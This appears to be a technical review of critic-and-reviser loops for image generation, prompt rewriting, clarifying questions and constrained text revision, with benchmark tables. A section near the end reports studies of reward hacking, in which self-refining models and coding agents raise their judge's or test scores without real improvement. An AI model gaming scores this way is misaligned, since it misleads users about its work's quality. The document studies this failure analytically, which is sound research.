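*Iterative Refinement Improves Compositional Image Generation* (Jaiswal, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop with four parts. A generator draws a picture, and a verifier scores it by answering yes-or-no questions. A critic reads the prompt, the picture, the scores and its own earlier instructions, then writes the next instruction for an editor. The verifier also acts as the judge, because the system uses its scores to choose which picture to return. A small Gemini 2.5 Flash model serves as both verifier and critic.

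With each instruction, the critic chooses one of four actions:

- **Stop** ends work on the picture.
- **Continue** edits the latest picture.
- **Backtrack** discards the latest picture and edits the one before it.
- **Restart** generates a new picture from the prompt and the critic's instruction.

One prompt was for a lively pink flamingo spreading its wings as it dances in a rainforest. The first picture showed a flamingo grazing in a field. The critic chose to continue from that picture and asked for a rainforest, which the editor added. It then asked for a more animated bird, but the editor treated "animated" as a drawing style. The critic backtracked to the rainforest picture and asked for spread wings and a dance. The next picture matched the prompt.

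Most of the benefit seems to come from continued editing. Removing backtracking and restarting only lowered the share of prompts solved from 69.7% to 67.3%.

### Side by side or one after another

The system has a fixed budget of calls to the generator or editor. With 16 calls, it can draw 16 independent pictures and let the verifier pick one, work on a single picture for 16 rounds, or split the calls, for example into two streams of eight rounds. Jaiswal and colleagues compared these splits on ConceptMix, a benchmark whose prompts combine up to seven concepts such as objects, colours, styles and positions. A prompt counts as solved only if the picture satisfies every question about it. The figures are the percentages of prompts solved among those with five to seven concepts, where drawing a single picture solved 32.3%.

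| Pictures | All side by side | Two streams | One stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41.1 | 41.3 | 48.4 |
| 8 | 44.8 | 57.6 | 60.0 |
| 16 | 52.1 | 69.6 | 69.2 |

Generating eight pictures in succession worked better than generating 16 independently, but the loop needs several rounds. Eight streams of two rounds solved 53.4%, hardly more than 16 independent pictures, while four streams of four rounds solved 66.3%.

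The next table compares independent pictures with two parallel streams of refinement, at equal budgets, for three image models. The last two columns are scores out of 100 from another benchmark, T2I-CompBench.

| Image model | One concept, % | Seven concepts, % | Position in depth | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 92.8 → 96.5 | 49.6 → 66.5 | 63.1 → 76.9 | 92.6 → 92.6 |
| Nano Banana | 93.8 → 93.8 | 55.4 → 63.7 | 81.2 → 89.1 | 89.8 → 92.1 |
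| GPT-Image-1 | 94.2 → 97.7 | 51.3 → 61.9 | 83.9 → 89.6 | 91.6 → 91.1 |

Refinement helps most where the first pictures are often wrong, as the benefit condition predicts. On a third benchmark, TIIF-Bench, a single stream of refinement scored 85.4 overall against 85.2 for independent pictures, but its score on relations between objects fell from 88.3 to 80.5.

The budgets are not quite equal, because they leave out the critic's calls, which only the loop needs. The verifier's questions may also have helped the loop. In the published example, they have the same form as the benchmark's own ("Is the number of hills exactly 3?"). If the loop used the benchmark's questions, its critic could aim each edit at a question used in the evaluation. The independent pictures had the same verifier, but it could only choose among them.

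### Who marks the pictures

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the ConceptMix pictures, so the critic and the evaluator came from the same model family. They may misread pictures in the same way, and the loop would then produce pictures that score well but would not satisfy a person. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that every vision-language model it tested favoured its own captions, and that Qwen models tended to favour one another's. This is only indirect evidence here, because captions are text and the critic does not draw the pictures.

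Other results suggest that the gain does not come from the critic and evaluator sharing a model family. Refinement also helped on T2I-CompBench, where GPT-4o was the evaluator. On a sample of ConceptMix prompts, refinement solved 72.3% with a GPT-5 critic, 69.7% with the usual Gemini critic, and 66.3% with the open model Qwen3-VL-32B. Gemini Pro was the best critic at 74.0%, but the evaluator used the same model.

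Human raters also preferred the loop's refined pictures, choosing them 58.7% of the time. Jaiswal and colleagues showed 150 pairs of pictures to 75 people, with three people judging each pair. The result is consistent with the size of the automatic gains. If people choose the fully correct picture when only one of the two is correct, and otherwise choose at random, the automatic lead of 17 to 19 points on such prompts would produce a preference of about 58% to 59%.

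The reported 83.4% agreement between people and the evaluator is less reassuring, because people answered yes to 91% of the questions. If agreement was also measured per question, a program that always answered yes would have agreed with people 91% of the time.

In a further test, people judged correctness directly. The task was to remove objects from a scene one by one without leaving traces, such as the shadow of a removed ladder. People accepted every step in 43 of 56 scenes when a critic guided the retries, and in 36 when the system chose among four independent candidates at each step. This difference is in the same direction as the earlier results, but it is only seven scenes.

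### Starting from a photograph

The result reverses when the user supplies the picture. *EditAgent* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two strategies with the same editor and judge, and allowed each four edits. One strategy kept editing its latest result. The other made two edits of the original photograph and, if the judge rejected both, revised the prompt and made two more from the original. Five professional Photoshop editors preferred the second strategy in 102 of 144 cases and the first in 28, with 14 ties.

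Xu and colleagues attribute the result to small errors that build up when the system edits its own output. These errors matter more for a photograph, where everything outside the edit should stay the same, than for a picture generated from a prompt. Both strategies used feedback, so the experiment compares starting points for a revision and is not evidence against critique.

Feedback also cannot help an editor that is unable to make the change. In a separate test of 600 requests, the general-purpose editor produced nothing usable for 256, and specialised tools produced usable results for 175 of those. Jaiswal and colleagues saw the same problem when their editor never managed to place a carrot in front of a pine tree.

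### Keeping the best picture so far

According to their pseudocode, Jaiswal and colleagues' system returns the best picture from the last round. A better one from an earlier round is lost unless the critic backtracks to it. Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *MAESTRO*, avoid this by comparing every new picture with the best one so far. Their system, mostly built at Google, revises the prompt and leaves the pictures alone:

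1. A language model rewrites the user's prompt, following general advice for image prompts. It also turns the original prompt into yes-or-no questions.
2. Imagen 3 draws a picture, and Gemini 1.5 Pro answers the questions about it.
3. For each "no", a critic explains the fault and suggests a remedy, and a model works the suggestions into a new prompt. A second critic proposes another prompt from its general impression of the picture.
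4. A model checks both prompts against the questions, in case the rewriting has altered the request.
5. Imagen 3 draws the new pictures, and a judge compares them with the best so far. The next round starts from the winner.

One user wanted an antique book with "knowledge is power" on the cover in thick, flowing gold calligraphy. The critic found the lettering too thin, so the next prompt asked for thick gold paint with visible brushstrokes. The judge votes six times on each pair of pictures, with each picture shown first in three of the votes, because models used as judges tend to favour one position. The process generates at most eight pictures.

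Keeping the best version gives a simple guarantee if the judge assigns each picture a fixed score *q*. Let *b*ₜ be the best picture after round *t* and *n*ₜ the new one. Then:

*q*(*b*ₜ) = max(*q*(*b*ₜ₋₁), *q*(*n*ₜ)) ≥ *q*(*b*ₜ₋₁)

*COMFYCLAW* (2026) describes a system that gives 60% of the weight to the share of requirements met and 40% to a quality rating. It returns the picture with the highest total, so the score of the returned picture cannot fall from one round to the next. Maestro's guarantee is weaker because its judge only compares pairs, and could choose B over A, C over B and then A over C. The program also breaks tied votes at random.

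Under either rule, the fit to the intent can still fall. In *Test-time scaling of diffusions with flow maps* (2025), the prompt was an analogue clock showing exactly 4:45, and a vision-language model scored each picture by answering whether the clock showed that time. The search found a picture that scored highly but had "4:45" written on the clock face and the hands in the wrong place. A system that keeps the highest-scoring version would keep this picture even if an earlier one had been right and scored slightly lower.

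More rounds give the judge more chances to approve a wrong picture. Suppose a generator gets a hard prompt right in 5% of pictures, and the judge approves 90% of right pictures and 10% of wrong ones. If the system keeps the first picture the judge approves, and the errors are independent, it will have an approved picture within eight attempts for 70% of such prompts, but a right one for only about 23% of them. That is still much better than the 5% from a single attempt, though the approval rate is about three times the true success rate.

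The rule does protect good pictures from a bad critic. A false objection wastes one generated picture, but the better version is lost only if the judge also prefers the worse one. Filtering out harmful edits in this way raises the fixed point in the two-rate model. The filter works less well if one model is both critic and judge, as in Maestro, because the model will probably make many of the same mistakes in both roles.

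Maestro's gains were measured on prompts for which Imagen 3 had failed to get a perfect score in eight attempts. The score is the average result on yes-or-no questions like those that guide the critics. It rose from 0.826 to 0.921 on one set of prompts and from 0.772 to 0.882 on the other. Rewriting the prompt once, without a critic, accounted for about a third of each gain. Maestro was not compared with generating eight pictures from that first rewrite and having the judge pick the best.

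Maestro's experiments used Gemini models as critic, judge and evaluator throughout, and the alternative evaluators were Gemini models too. The only human check was a preliminary study in which three of the team's colleagues compared Maestro's pictures with those of one rival. They preferred Maestro's, matching the automatic comparison, but three people's preferences are weak evidence for the whole set of results.

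Rewriting prompts does not help every image model. In *MultiBanana*, Oshima, Miyake and colleagues (2025) used a similar loop for pictures that combine elements from up to eight reference images. GPT-Image-1 improved on all six groups of tasks, by at most 0.27 points on a ten-point scale. Nano Banana got worse on four of the six, which Oshima and colleagues attribute to the rewriting losing details of the original instruction.

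### A layout that a program can count

Image models often draw the wrong number of objects when a prompt asks for more than about ten of one kind. *CountLoop* (Mondal, Nag and colleagues, 2025) therefore converts the prompt into a layout first. A vision-language model writes one entry for each object, with its position, size, depth and colour, and records how the objects relate. If the prompt asks for 140 oranges, a simple program could check that the layout has 140 entries.

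The picture may still contain the wrong number of objects, because the generator can merge objects or leave them out. To reduce these errors, CountLoop draws the objects one at a time, from back to front. An object detector then counts them in the finished picture, and another model rates how the picture looks. The critic turns both results into written feedback, and a language model edits the layout, for example by adding missing objects or moving overlapping ones apart. Most prompts need no more than three rounds.

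The figures below show how far off the count was on average across 200 prompts, each for 30 to 200 objects of one kind.

| Version | Average error |
|---|---|
| Layout and drawing, no refinement | 11.27 |
| Best of three attempts with new random seeds | 10.90 |
| Refinement, critic with neither detector nor rating of looks | 29.59 |
| Refinement, critic with rating of looks only | 15.49 |
| Refinement, critic with detector only | 9.27 |
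| Refinement, critic with both | 7.59 |

The third row is the most useful for designing a critic. When a vision-language model judged the count without a detector, the error was more than twice that of no refinement, presumably because the model kept correcting layouts that were already close. With a detector, the same loop had a lower error than both no refinement and random retries.

CountLoop produced the exact number on 20% of the prompts, compared with 6% for its best rival, which had an error of 14.55. Using a stronger counting model, CountGD++, in the critic raised the exact rate to 29%, but CountGD++ also scored the results. A separate detector found a lower average error for this version (5.33), so some of the improvement is probably real.

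Thirty designers and AI artists rated the count accuracy of five systems. CountLoop came first with 4.6 out of 5, and SLD, another system that corrects pictures with a language model, came second with 4.2. CountLoop also came first by the detector's counts, but SLD came fourth on the crowded scenes, with an average error of almost 30. The ratings therefore only partly confirm the detector's results, as Mondal and colleagues argue they do. The raters also saw pictures from benchmarks with few objects, and it is doubtful that many of them counted every object in the crowded pictures, such as 140 oranges.

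### How well the critics see

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable*, tested vision-language models on counting, using pictures people had already labelled. The best of 20 set-ups with open models reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.76, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Larger commercial models also struggled with hard cases. GPT-5.5 counted the leaflets of a clover correctly in 60% of the pictures where people could count them, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 57%. Newer models have since replaced both and may do better.

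The models also counted objects in pictures that people had rejected. Only 16% of the traffic-light pictures from one generator, FLUX.2-dev, were fit to count, and most of the others had faults such as several signal heads on one pole. Many set-ups passed them anyway if the number looked right. This reversed the ranking of two generators. People scored Z-Image above FLUX.2-dev (71.3% against 66.6%), but all four set-ups tested put FLUX.2-dev first. The order depends on the traffic lights, so it is weak evidence of which generator is better in general. But a loop with such a judge would be just as likely to keep a malformed picture.

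Splitting a request into questions does not remove the problem, because errors accumulate across questions. One model answered 97% of yes-or-no questions about counts correctly, but its answers singled out the right number in only 90% of the pictures. Maestro's book prompt produced ten questions. If a critic had a 97% chance of answering each one correctly, independently of the others, it would raise at least one false objection to a perfect picture about 26% of the time.

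For relations between objects, *KnowVis* (2026) reports that its judge agreed with people on 89% of 774 questions (kappa 0.75). Agreement was lower in some categories that test attribute binding, or whether each object has the right properties, as in a red cube beside a blue ball. In *Everything in Its Place* (2026), agreement on spatial questions was close to 80%, and lowest on questions that required reasoning about positions as well as seeing them.

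A detector can check some spatial relations, but it is less useful for this than for counting. *SANEval* (2026) checks "left of" by comparing the centres of the boxes that a detector draws around two objects. The same method cannot check "behind" or "in front of", because the boxes contain no depth information.

Measurements can help even when a model makes the final judgement. Xu and colleagues asked a model to pick a usable edit from several candidates. It succeeded in 71.6% of cases when it scored each candidate alone and 73.6% when it saw them together. They then gave it a record for each candidate, with close-ups, a map of what had changed, and measurements of colour and geometry, and its success rose to 81.3%. The records helped most with enhancement, where a correct edit changes the picture only slightly. Seeing the enhancement candidates together had cut the model's success from 65.0%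 to 36.8%, and the records raised it to 80.3%.

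## Rewriting an incomplete instruction, and drifting from it

A critic judges an output against the request, but the request may leave out the detail that determines which output is right. Suppose the chemist asks for a benzaldehyde with one hydroxy group and one methoxy group but does not say where on the ring they go. Ten molecules fit, including vanillin and isovanillin. Several critics would probably all choose vanillin, by far the best known, and the loop would stop. A chemist who wanted isovanillin would not learn from their agreement that the request was ambiguous, because every critic made the same guess from the same words.

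Further rounds cannot correct the guess. What the agents write depends on the request, their general knowledge and chance, and only the request depends on what this chemist wants. A theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, makes the limit exact. Let *θ* be the output the person wants, *x* the request and *d* everything the agents produce from it. Then:

*I*(*θ*; *d*) ≤ *I*(*θ*; *x*)

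Here *I* measures how much one variable reveals about another. If 70% of the chemists who send this request want vanillin, debating the request can return the intended molecule at most 70% of the time on average.

Critique can still help agents reach that ceiling, for instance when one agent points out a clue in the wording that the first draft didn't reflect. Agents can raise the ceiling by finding evidence elsewhere, such as in an earlier message or a file in the same project. When only the person knows the missing detail, the system has to guess, ask or return more than one output.

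### Writing a guess into the instruction

*T2I-Copilot* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a prompt about a Mustang thundering across an open plain, where "Mustang" could mean a car or a horse. Most image models drew a car, and one drew both. In the paper's system, an agent first lists the unclear parts of a prompt and writes a question about each. The user or a language model then answers the questions. A setting controls how freely the language model may answer, from keeping strictly to the user's words to adding its own details.

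Many of these additions are harmless, such as the plain white plate the model assumed for a picture of two cupcakes. The choice matters more for an astronaut with a flag patch, where Imagen 3 defaulted to the US flag and HunyuanDiT, another image model, to the Chinese one. A language model that picks the flag is still choosing a default, but it records the assumption where a user could find and correct it.

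The critic that scores the picture also receives this record, so a guess that the Mustang is a car could lower the score of a good picture of a horse. The published tests would not reveal such a mistake because they use VQAScore, the probability that a vision-language model answers yes when asked whether a picture shows the prompt, and a picture of either kind of Mustang could score well.

*PromptSculptor* (Xiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that adds much more. One agent infers what a vague prompt means, and another adds objects, lighting and background. If someone wants a birthday painting for a friend who is "like a lion", the first agent may take the lion as a metaphor for courage.

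Twenty volunteers tried the system on 60 deliberately vague prompts of their own. They gave its first pictures an average of 80 out of 100, compared with 75 when GPT-4 simply added detail and 70 for the original prompts. They needed 2.35 changes before they were satisfied, compared with 6.08 with the original prompts. This is fairly good evidence that guessing what users want helps, because the volunteers knew what they had intended when they rated the pictures. However, some of the higher rating may only reflect prettier pictures.

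Mol-Debate's rewriter has stricter rules. It must keep the instruction's meaning and every keyword, and it must not add requirements. If it follows them, it can make a stated position on the ring harder to overlook, but it cannot add one that the chemist left out.

In one of Zhang and colleagues' case studies, the critics disagreed about where a nitro group should go, and the rewriter responded with explicit constraints. This was a clarification if the request had specified the position, but otherwise the rewriter broke its own rule by choosing for the user. Such disagreement is a useful sign that the request has two readings, and the system could have shown it to the user.

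### Asking the person

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much asking clarifying questions helps a coding agent. Its 100 tasks come from real freelance jobs on Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. The opening request leaves out important requirements. A model playing the client has the full list and answers the agent's questions, but only until coding begins. The figures are the percentages of tasks for which the finished software passed every test.

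| Coding model | No contact with the client | Questions answered | Full requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6 | 49 | 75 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5 | 39 | 71 |

The gain is far larger than any from critique alone in the code studies described earlier. Part of it arises because the tests expect particular inputs and outputs that an agent without contact may have to guess. Still, more reviewing would not have supplied them.

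The agents sometimes misunderstood the client's answers. Across nine models, they misdescribed between 2.8% and 6.4% of the requirements that the client had fully disclosed. GPT-6 Astra did best overall but failed 33 of the 100 tasks.

The agents in this experiment had instructions to ask questions. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shortened the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified and found that models asked nothing unless the prompt told them to. When they had to ask, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full issues, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. Only Claude Sonnet 4 (89% accuracy) and Claude Sonnet 3.5 (84%) were good at telling a vague issue from a complete one.

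Newer models still often fail to ask for missing information. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) removed the goal, the context (such as which file to use) or a constraint (such as a ban on opening certain records) from 48 computer tasks. It tested five models, each in four harnesses (the programs that supply a model with tools and context). The last column gives an estimate of how many more runs would have succeeded if someone had answered the agents' questions.

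| Missing from the instruction | Finished the task, % | Obeyed the constraints, % | Both, % | Estimated gain from answers, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | |
| Goal | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | +24.1 |
| Context | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | +9.6 |
| Constraint | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | +3.2 |

When the instruction left out a constraint, agents finished the task as often as before, but none of the 2,880 runs both finished it and stayed within the intended limits. The person has to live with the result even though nobody told the agent about the limit. Unlike a missing goal, a missing constraint gives the agent no reason to stop and ask, and a critic given the same instruction would not detect the problem either.

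The gains are estimates because nobody answered the agents' questions. Huang and colleagues optimistically assumed that an agent that asked would then do as well as it did with the full instruction. When information was missing or ambiguous, three of the harnesses asked a question in only about one run in ten on average, and the fourth in about one in four.

The questions agents ask are often poor. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for a user. On tasks that involve finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and no other model asked in more than 5%. Across all tasks, only 24% of the 609 questions were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already stated. On the information tasks, even when an agent asked about the right thing, its result met the requirement in only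 10 of 33 cases.

Asking more questions is therefore not enough. *Asking What Matters* (2026) warns that excess questions waste the user's effort and fill the agent's prompt with material it cannot use. Training seems to improve agents' judgement about when to ask, as well as their habit of asking. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), Scale AI trained a 32-billion-parameter model on a score that penalises both needless questions and unnoticed gaps, and the model then also completed more tasks. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent trained to clarify, which asked questions in response to 85.6% of vague instructions and was right about whether to ask in 84% of cases overall.

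### Choosing the question, or showing the options

Wen, Hegemann and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation*, give a rule for choosing which question to ask. For each feature *v* of the picture, such as its subject or style, the system estimates the value of asking as:

value(*v*) = *α*_v × *H*(*v*), where *H*(*v*) = −Σ *p*(*s*) log *p*(*s*)

Here *p*(*s*) is the estimated chance that the user wants option *s*, and *α*_v is how much the feature affects the result. *H* is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. With logarithms to base 2, *H* is 1 if a horse and a car are equally likely and 0.29 if the car has a 95% chance. But the estimates come from a language model, and if the model doesn't include a horse among the options, the entropy is zero and the system doesn't ask.

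The user answers by choosing among up to five pictures that differ mainly in one feature. Wen and colleagues tested the method with simulated users on 29 professional design tasks and measured how closely the final picture resembled a reference picture.

| Method | Similarity to the reference |
|---|---|
| User's first prompt | 0.471 |
| Automatic rewriting | 0.513 |
| Questions chosen freely by a language model | 0.596 |
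| Questions chosen by the rule | 0.613 |

Most of the improvement came from asking at all, and the rule added little. The table is suggestive at best because the margins of error are wide, from 0.14 to 0.32, and the differences were much smaller on a second set of everyday requests. Results were more positive in a study of 128 real users, where those who used the method rated the match with their intention 19.8% higher than those who wrote their own prompts. The study had no group with automatic rewriting.

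A system can also skip the question and return two pictures, one of a horse and one of a car. This takes one extra picture, and the user can choose at a glance. It works less well when several details are missing, since covering three details with two options each takes eight outputs. For an application that costs $200 to build, like the game maker, even two versions are expensive.

The outputs also have to differ in the right way, because a model that always draws a car will produce eight cars in eight samples. Chen and colleagues raise the related objection that users who can only pick among pictures cannot describe what they want when none of them fits. Wen and colleagues avoid this problem with an "Other" option that lets the user type an answer.

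Mol-Debate could return all of its surviving candidates with almost no extra work, instead of drawing one at random. Zhang and colleagues suggest exposing the preferences behind the choice so that a user can steer it.

### Details that arrive later

Once a person answers a question, the system has to combine the answer with the original request. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, studied how well models do this. They split 600 complete instructions into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores averaged 39% lower than when the model got the whole instruction at once.

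Two further experiments repeated the pieces to see if that would help. These are average scores over four tasks, including writing code and database queries:

| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces as a list, in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, repeating the earlier ones | 61.8 | 65.3 |
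| One piece per turn, then a full recap | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The recap contains the same information as the list, but GPT-4o scored 14 points lower with it. The main difference is that the recap follows a conversation containing the model's own early attempts. Laban and colleagues found that models tended to answer too soon, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely on those answers even after the user supplied the real details. This suggests that a reviser in a critique loop should start again from one complete instruction after each clarification, without its old drafts in context.

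*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) disputes part of the explanation. The simulated users never corrected a wrong assumption, though a real person might. Rewriting the scattered input recovered much of the loss, which fits the good result for the list. This is the best case for an instruction rewriter, because it only has to gather what the person has already provided. The models that Laban and colleagues tested are now old, so the drop may be a different size in current ones.

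### Drift between rewrites

A rewriter that works on its own earlier output can move away from the request without making any large change. Mol-Debate's published pseudocode gives the rewriter the latest version of the instruction, and the proposers and critics then use the new one. The rule against new requirements therefore protects only the previous version. A hypothetical series of rewrites shows how changes could accumulate:

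| Version | Instruction |
|---|---|
| User's request | A Mustang thunders over an open plain in a cloud of dust |
| First rewrite | A powerful Mustang speeds over an open plain in a cloud of dust |
| Second rewrite | A Mustang with a roaring engine speeds over a dusty desert plain |
| Third rewrite | A red Ford Mustang races along a desert road |

A critic that reads only the third rewrite would approve a red car on a road, even though the rewrites have dropped the plain and the dust and the user may have wanted a horse. Even if each rewrite has only a 10% chance of adding or losing something important, independently of the others, about 27% of instructions will have changed in an important way after three rewrites.

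One safeguard against drift is to judge the picture by the user's own words. In *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (2026), the evaluator compares the picture with the original prompt and is not given the rewritten one. *CRAFT* (2025) builds its checking questions from the user's first prompt, as Maestro does, and requires any words in quotation marks to appear exactly in the picture.

Another safeguard is to let the rewriter leave a good prompt unchanged, which *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* also allows. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) sets out the principle that a well-designed rewriter should never do worse than no rewriting. Letting the rewriter keep the original prompt does not guarantee this, because it must still recognise when its own version is worse. Generating an image from each version and scoring both against the original prompt would come closer, though the comparison would only be as reliable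 as the judge.

PromptSculptor measures such a check. Its self-evaluation agent scores the first picture against the original prompt with CLIP, a model that rates how well a picture matches a text. If the score is too low, a vision-language model describes the picture, and the agent revises the prompt to restore what is missing.

| Prompt | CLIP score against the original prompt | Aesthetic score |
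|---|---|---|
| User's original | 0.289 | 5.87 |
| GPT-4 adds detail | 0.232 | 6.21 |
| PromptSculptor without the check | 0.257 | 6.68 |
| PromptSculptor with the check | 0.263 | 6.96 |

The added detail lowered the match by 0.032, and the check recovered 0.006 of that, or about a fifth. The recovery is weak evidence of a better fit, since the agent used the same measure to decide when to revise. Part of the loss is not drift, because a picture with a detailed background will match a short prompt less closely even if it contains everything the user asked for.

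Scoring a picture against the original instruction can reveal that a rewrite lost the open plain, but not whether the user meant the horse or the car. It could even push the system towards the wrong reading, because a picture of a literal lion at a birthday party might match the words better than a picture of a brave friend. Xiang and colleagues accept that a picture can score well and still miss the user's intent, and they added another agent to take feedback from the user.

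### When the score rises and the output does not improve

Even if the instruction never changes, a loop can drift from the intent by optimising its critic's score. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 revise 23 college application essays five times each. The same model, with a different prompt, commented on each draft and marked it out of ten. Three people also marked each draft using the same criteria, and no one saw more than one draft of the same essay.

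The model's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation was the only criterion on which both kept rising. Pan and colleagues suggest that the writer and the judge shared blind spots because they were the same model.

They also found that a fresh copy of the judge, which was given one draft at a time and took no part in the revision, gave marks close to the human ones. This fits poorly with the idea that the essays had come to exploit a flaw in the model's scoring, since the fresh copy should then have overrated them too. The gap between the judge's marks and the human ones also became statistically insignificant when the writer and the judge were given different numbers of earlier drafts. At least some of the inflation seems to come from the shared history, perhaps because a judge marks more generously when it has a record of the writer following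 its advice. A loop can guard against this with little extra computation by having a judge with no memory of earlier rounds score each version.

The effect was weaker with GPT-4, and human raters also thought its later drafts improved. Both models are now very old. Human preferences for Jaiswal and colleagues' refined pictures agreed with the automatic scores, which is some counter-evidence.

When a system keeps the highest-scoring version, that version's score will tend to overstate its quality. Suppose a judge's score is the true quality plus a random error, and both follow normal distributions with the same spread. On average, the highest-scoring of eight independent drafts will score about 2.0 standard deviations of true quality above the average draft but be only about 1.0 better, so half of the apparent gain comes from the judge's random error. For quality to fall while the score rises,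 the judge's errors must be systematic, so that revisions can move towards what the judge overrates.

Scores from running a program can have the same problem. *SpecBench* (2026) includes an earlier study by Bingchen Zhao and colleagues at Weco AI, in which agents repeatedly revised code to raise an easily computed test score. In 73.8% of runs on KernelBench, where the task is to write faster programs for graphics processors, the score rose without any gain on the real task. The same happened in 46.8% of runs on ALE-Bench, a set of harder algorithm problems. Some of these cases may be due to overfitting or measurement noise rather than exploitation of a flaw, but the score misleads the user either way. A test that the agents never see during revision would expose these false gains.

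## What models do with correct feedback

Suppose a reviser receives a critic's correct feedback that the methoxy group in its molecule belongs at position 3, the hydroxy group belongs at position 4, and nothing else is wrong. The reviser can still move the wrong group, or fix the positions but break the ring. Parmar and colleagues could only roughly estimate the reviser's success rate (*p*_r in the benefit condition). Measuring it properly requires criticism that is always true and complete.

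### A checker that reports every fault

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, met this requirement by choosing tasks that a program can check in full. They used three families of constraints on a text:

- Exact length: the text must have an exact number of words and keep certain words or phrases.
- Lexical: given words must appear, sometimes at a set position or at the end of a sentence.
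- Compositional: the text must have a set number of sentences and either avoid certain words or keep every sentence within a length limit.

After each draft, the checker lists every remaining violation. For a length task, it gives the current and target word counts, the number of words to add or remove, and any missing phrases. The checker uses the same rules to decide success, which requires a single draft to meet all the constraints. Each of 19 models attempted 480 cases per family. For each case, the model wrote its own first draft and could revise it up to eight times, with all its earlier drafts and the checker's reports in view.

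The table shows the percentage of cases solved for seven of the models.

| Model | Length, first draft | Length, after revision | Lexical | Compositional | Mean of the three families |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7 | 96.2 | 82.3 | 99.8 | 92.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 | 79.4 | 50.8 | 97.3 | 75.8 |
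| Qwen3 32B | 0.8 | 30.0 | 40.2 | 97.9 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 2.3 | 15.6 | 43.3 | 70.6 | 43.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2 | 1.5 | 24.2 | 26.5 | 17.4 |

With correct feedback, the strongest models almost always reach the exact length, but many others do not. The mean success rate across all 19 models is 55.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never produced the exact length on its first attempt, so nearly all of its success came from revision. Luck cannot explain this, because nine independent drafts with a 5.2% chance each would include a correct one in at most 38% of cases.

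The weaker results still matter because a loop calls its reviser many times and designers often choose a cheap model. Size is a poor guide for choosing one. Llama 3.1 8B did better than Qwen3 32B, which has four times as many parameters. The prompt's format can matter as much as the model. When Jiang and colleagues replaced Llama's chat format with plain text, its success rate on length tasks fell from 79.0% to 47.7%.

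The team continued 144 failed runs from six of the smaller models to 32 revisions. Only 12 succeeded, ten of them from Llama, and 19 filled the model's context window.

A wrong word count is unusually easy to report and fix, because the checker can state the exact change required and most sentences can lose a word without harm. A failed test gives much less information about what to change in a large program, and moving one group on a molecule can break the rest of the string. Applying these results to molecules or large programs is therefore an inference. The closest molecular evidence is MolGVR, whose reviser fixed about one in five rejected molecules using reports that were accurate but far from complete.

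### The same draft, different revisers

A model might fail only because its first draft was worse. Jiang and colleagues tested this by giving pairs of models the same first drafts on 240 length tasks. Each row below compares Llama 3.1 8B with one other model by the percentage of cases solved.

| Other model | Llama's draft, Llama revises | Llama's draft, other revises | Other's draft, Llama revises | Other's draft, other revises |
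|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 76.2 | 17.1 | 84.6 | 15.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 76.2 | 33.8 | 81.2 | 25.4 |
| GLM-4 9B | 76.2 | 12.9 | 85.4 | 8.3 |

The results depended very heavily on which model revised the draft and only slightly on which model wrote it. Llama did slightly better revising the other models' drafts than its own, though that difference could be due to chance. The team chose length tasks because these models differ most on them, so the gaps between models would probably be smaller on other tasks.

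These results suggest testing models separately as proposers and as revisers, since a model that writes poor first drafts may be good at repairing them.

### Requested change and actual change

Length tasks also show what a reviser does wrong, because both the request and the response are numbers. Let *W*(*y*ₜ) be the word count of draft *t* and *N* the target. The error is *d*ₜ = *W*(*y*ₜ) − *N*. If the next revision changes the count by *a*ₜ words, then:

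*d*ₜ₊₁ = *d*ₜ + *a*ₜ

Suppose a draft has 120 words and the target is 100, so the checker asks for 20 fewer. The revision could go several ways:

| Words in the next draft | Actual change | New error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −20 | 0 | Exact correction |
| 112 | −8 | +12 | Right direction, too little |
| 75 | −45 | −25 | Right direction, but the error grows |
| 120, reworded | 0 | +20 | No progress |

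Jiang and colleagues asked models to make the same texts longer or shorter by 1 to 50 words, varying only the target. For each model, they plotted the median change in length against the requested change. A perfect reviser's response curve would be a straight diagonal line. The curves from 24 texts closely matched those from 48 new ones, so the patterns are stable features of each model.

Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, affected two models differently. An edit can count in more than one column because it can go in the right direction and still overshoot.

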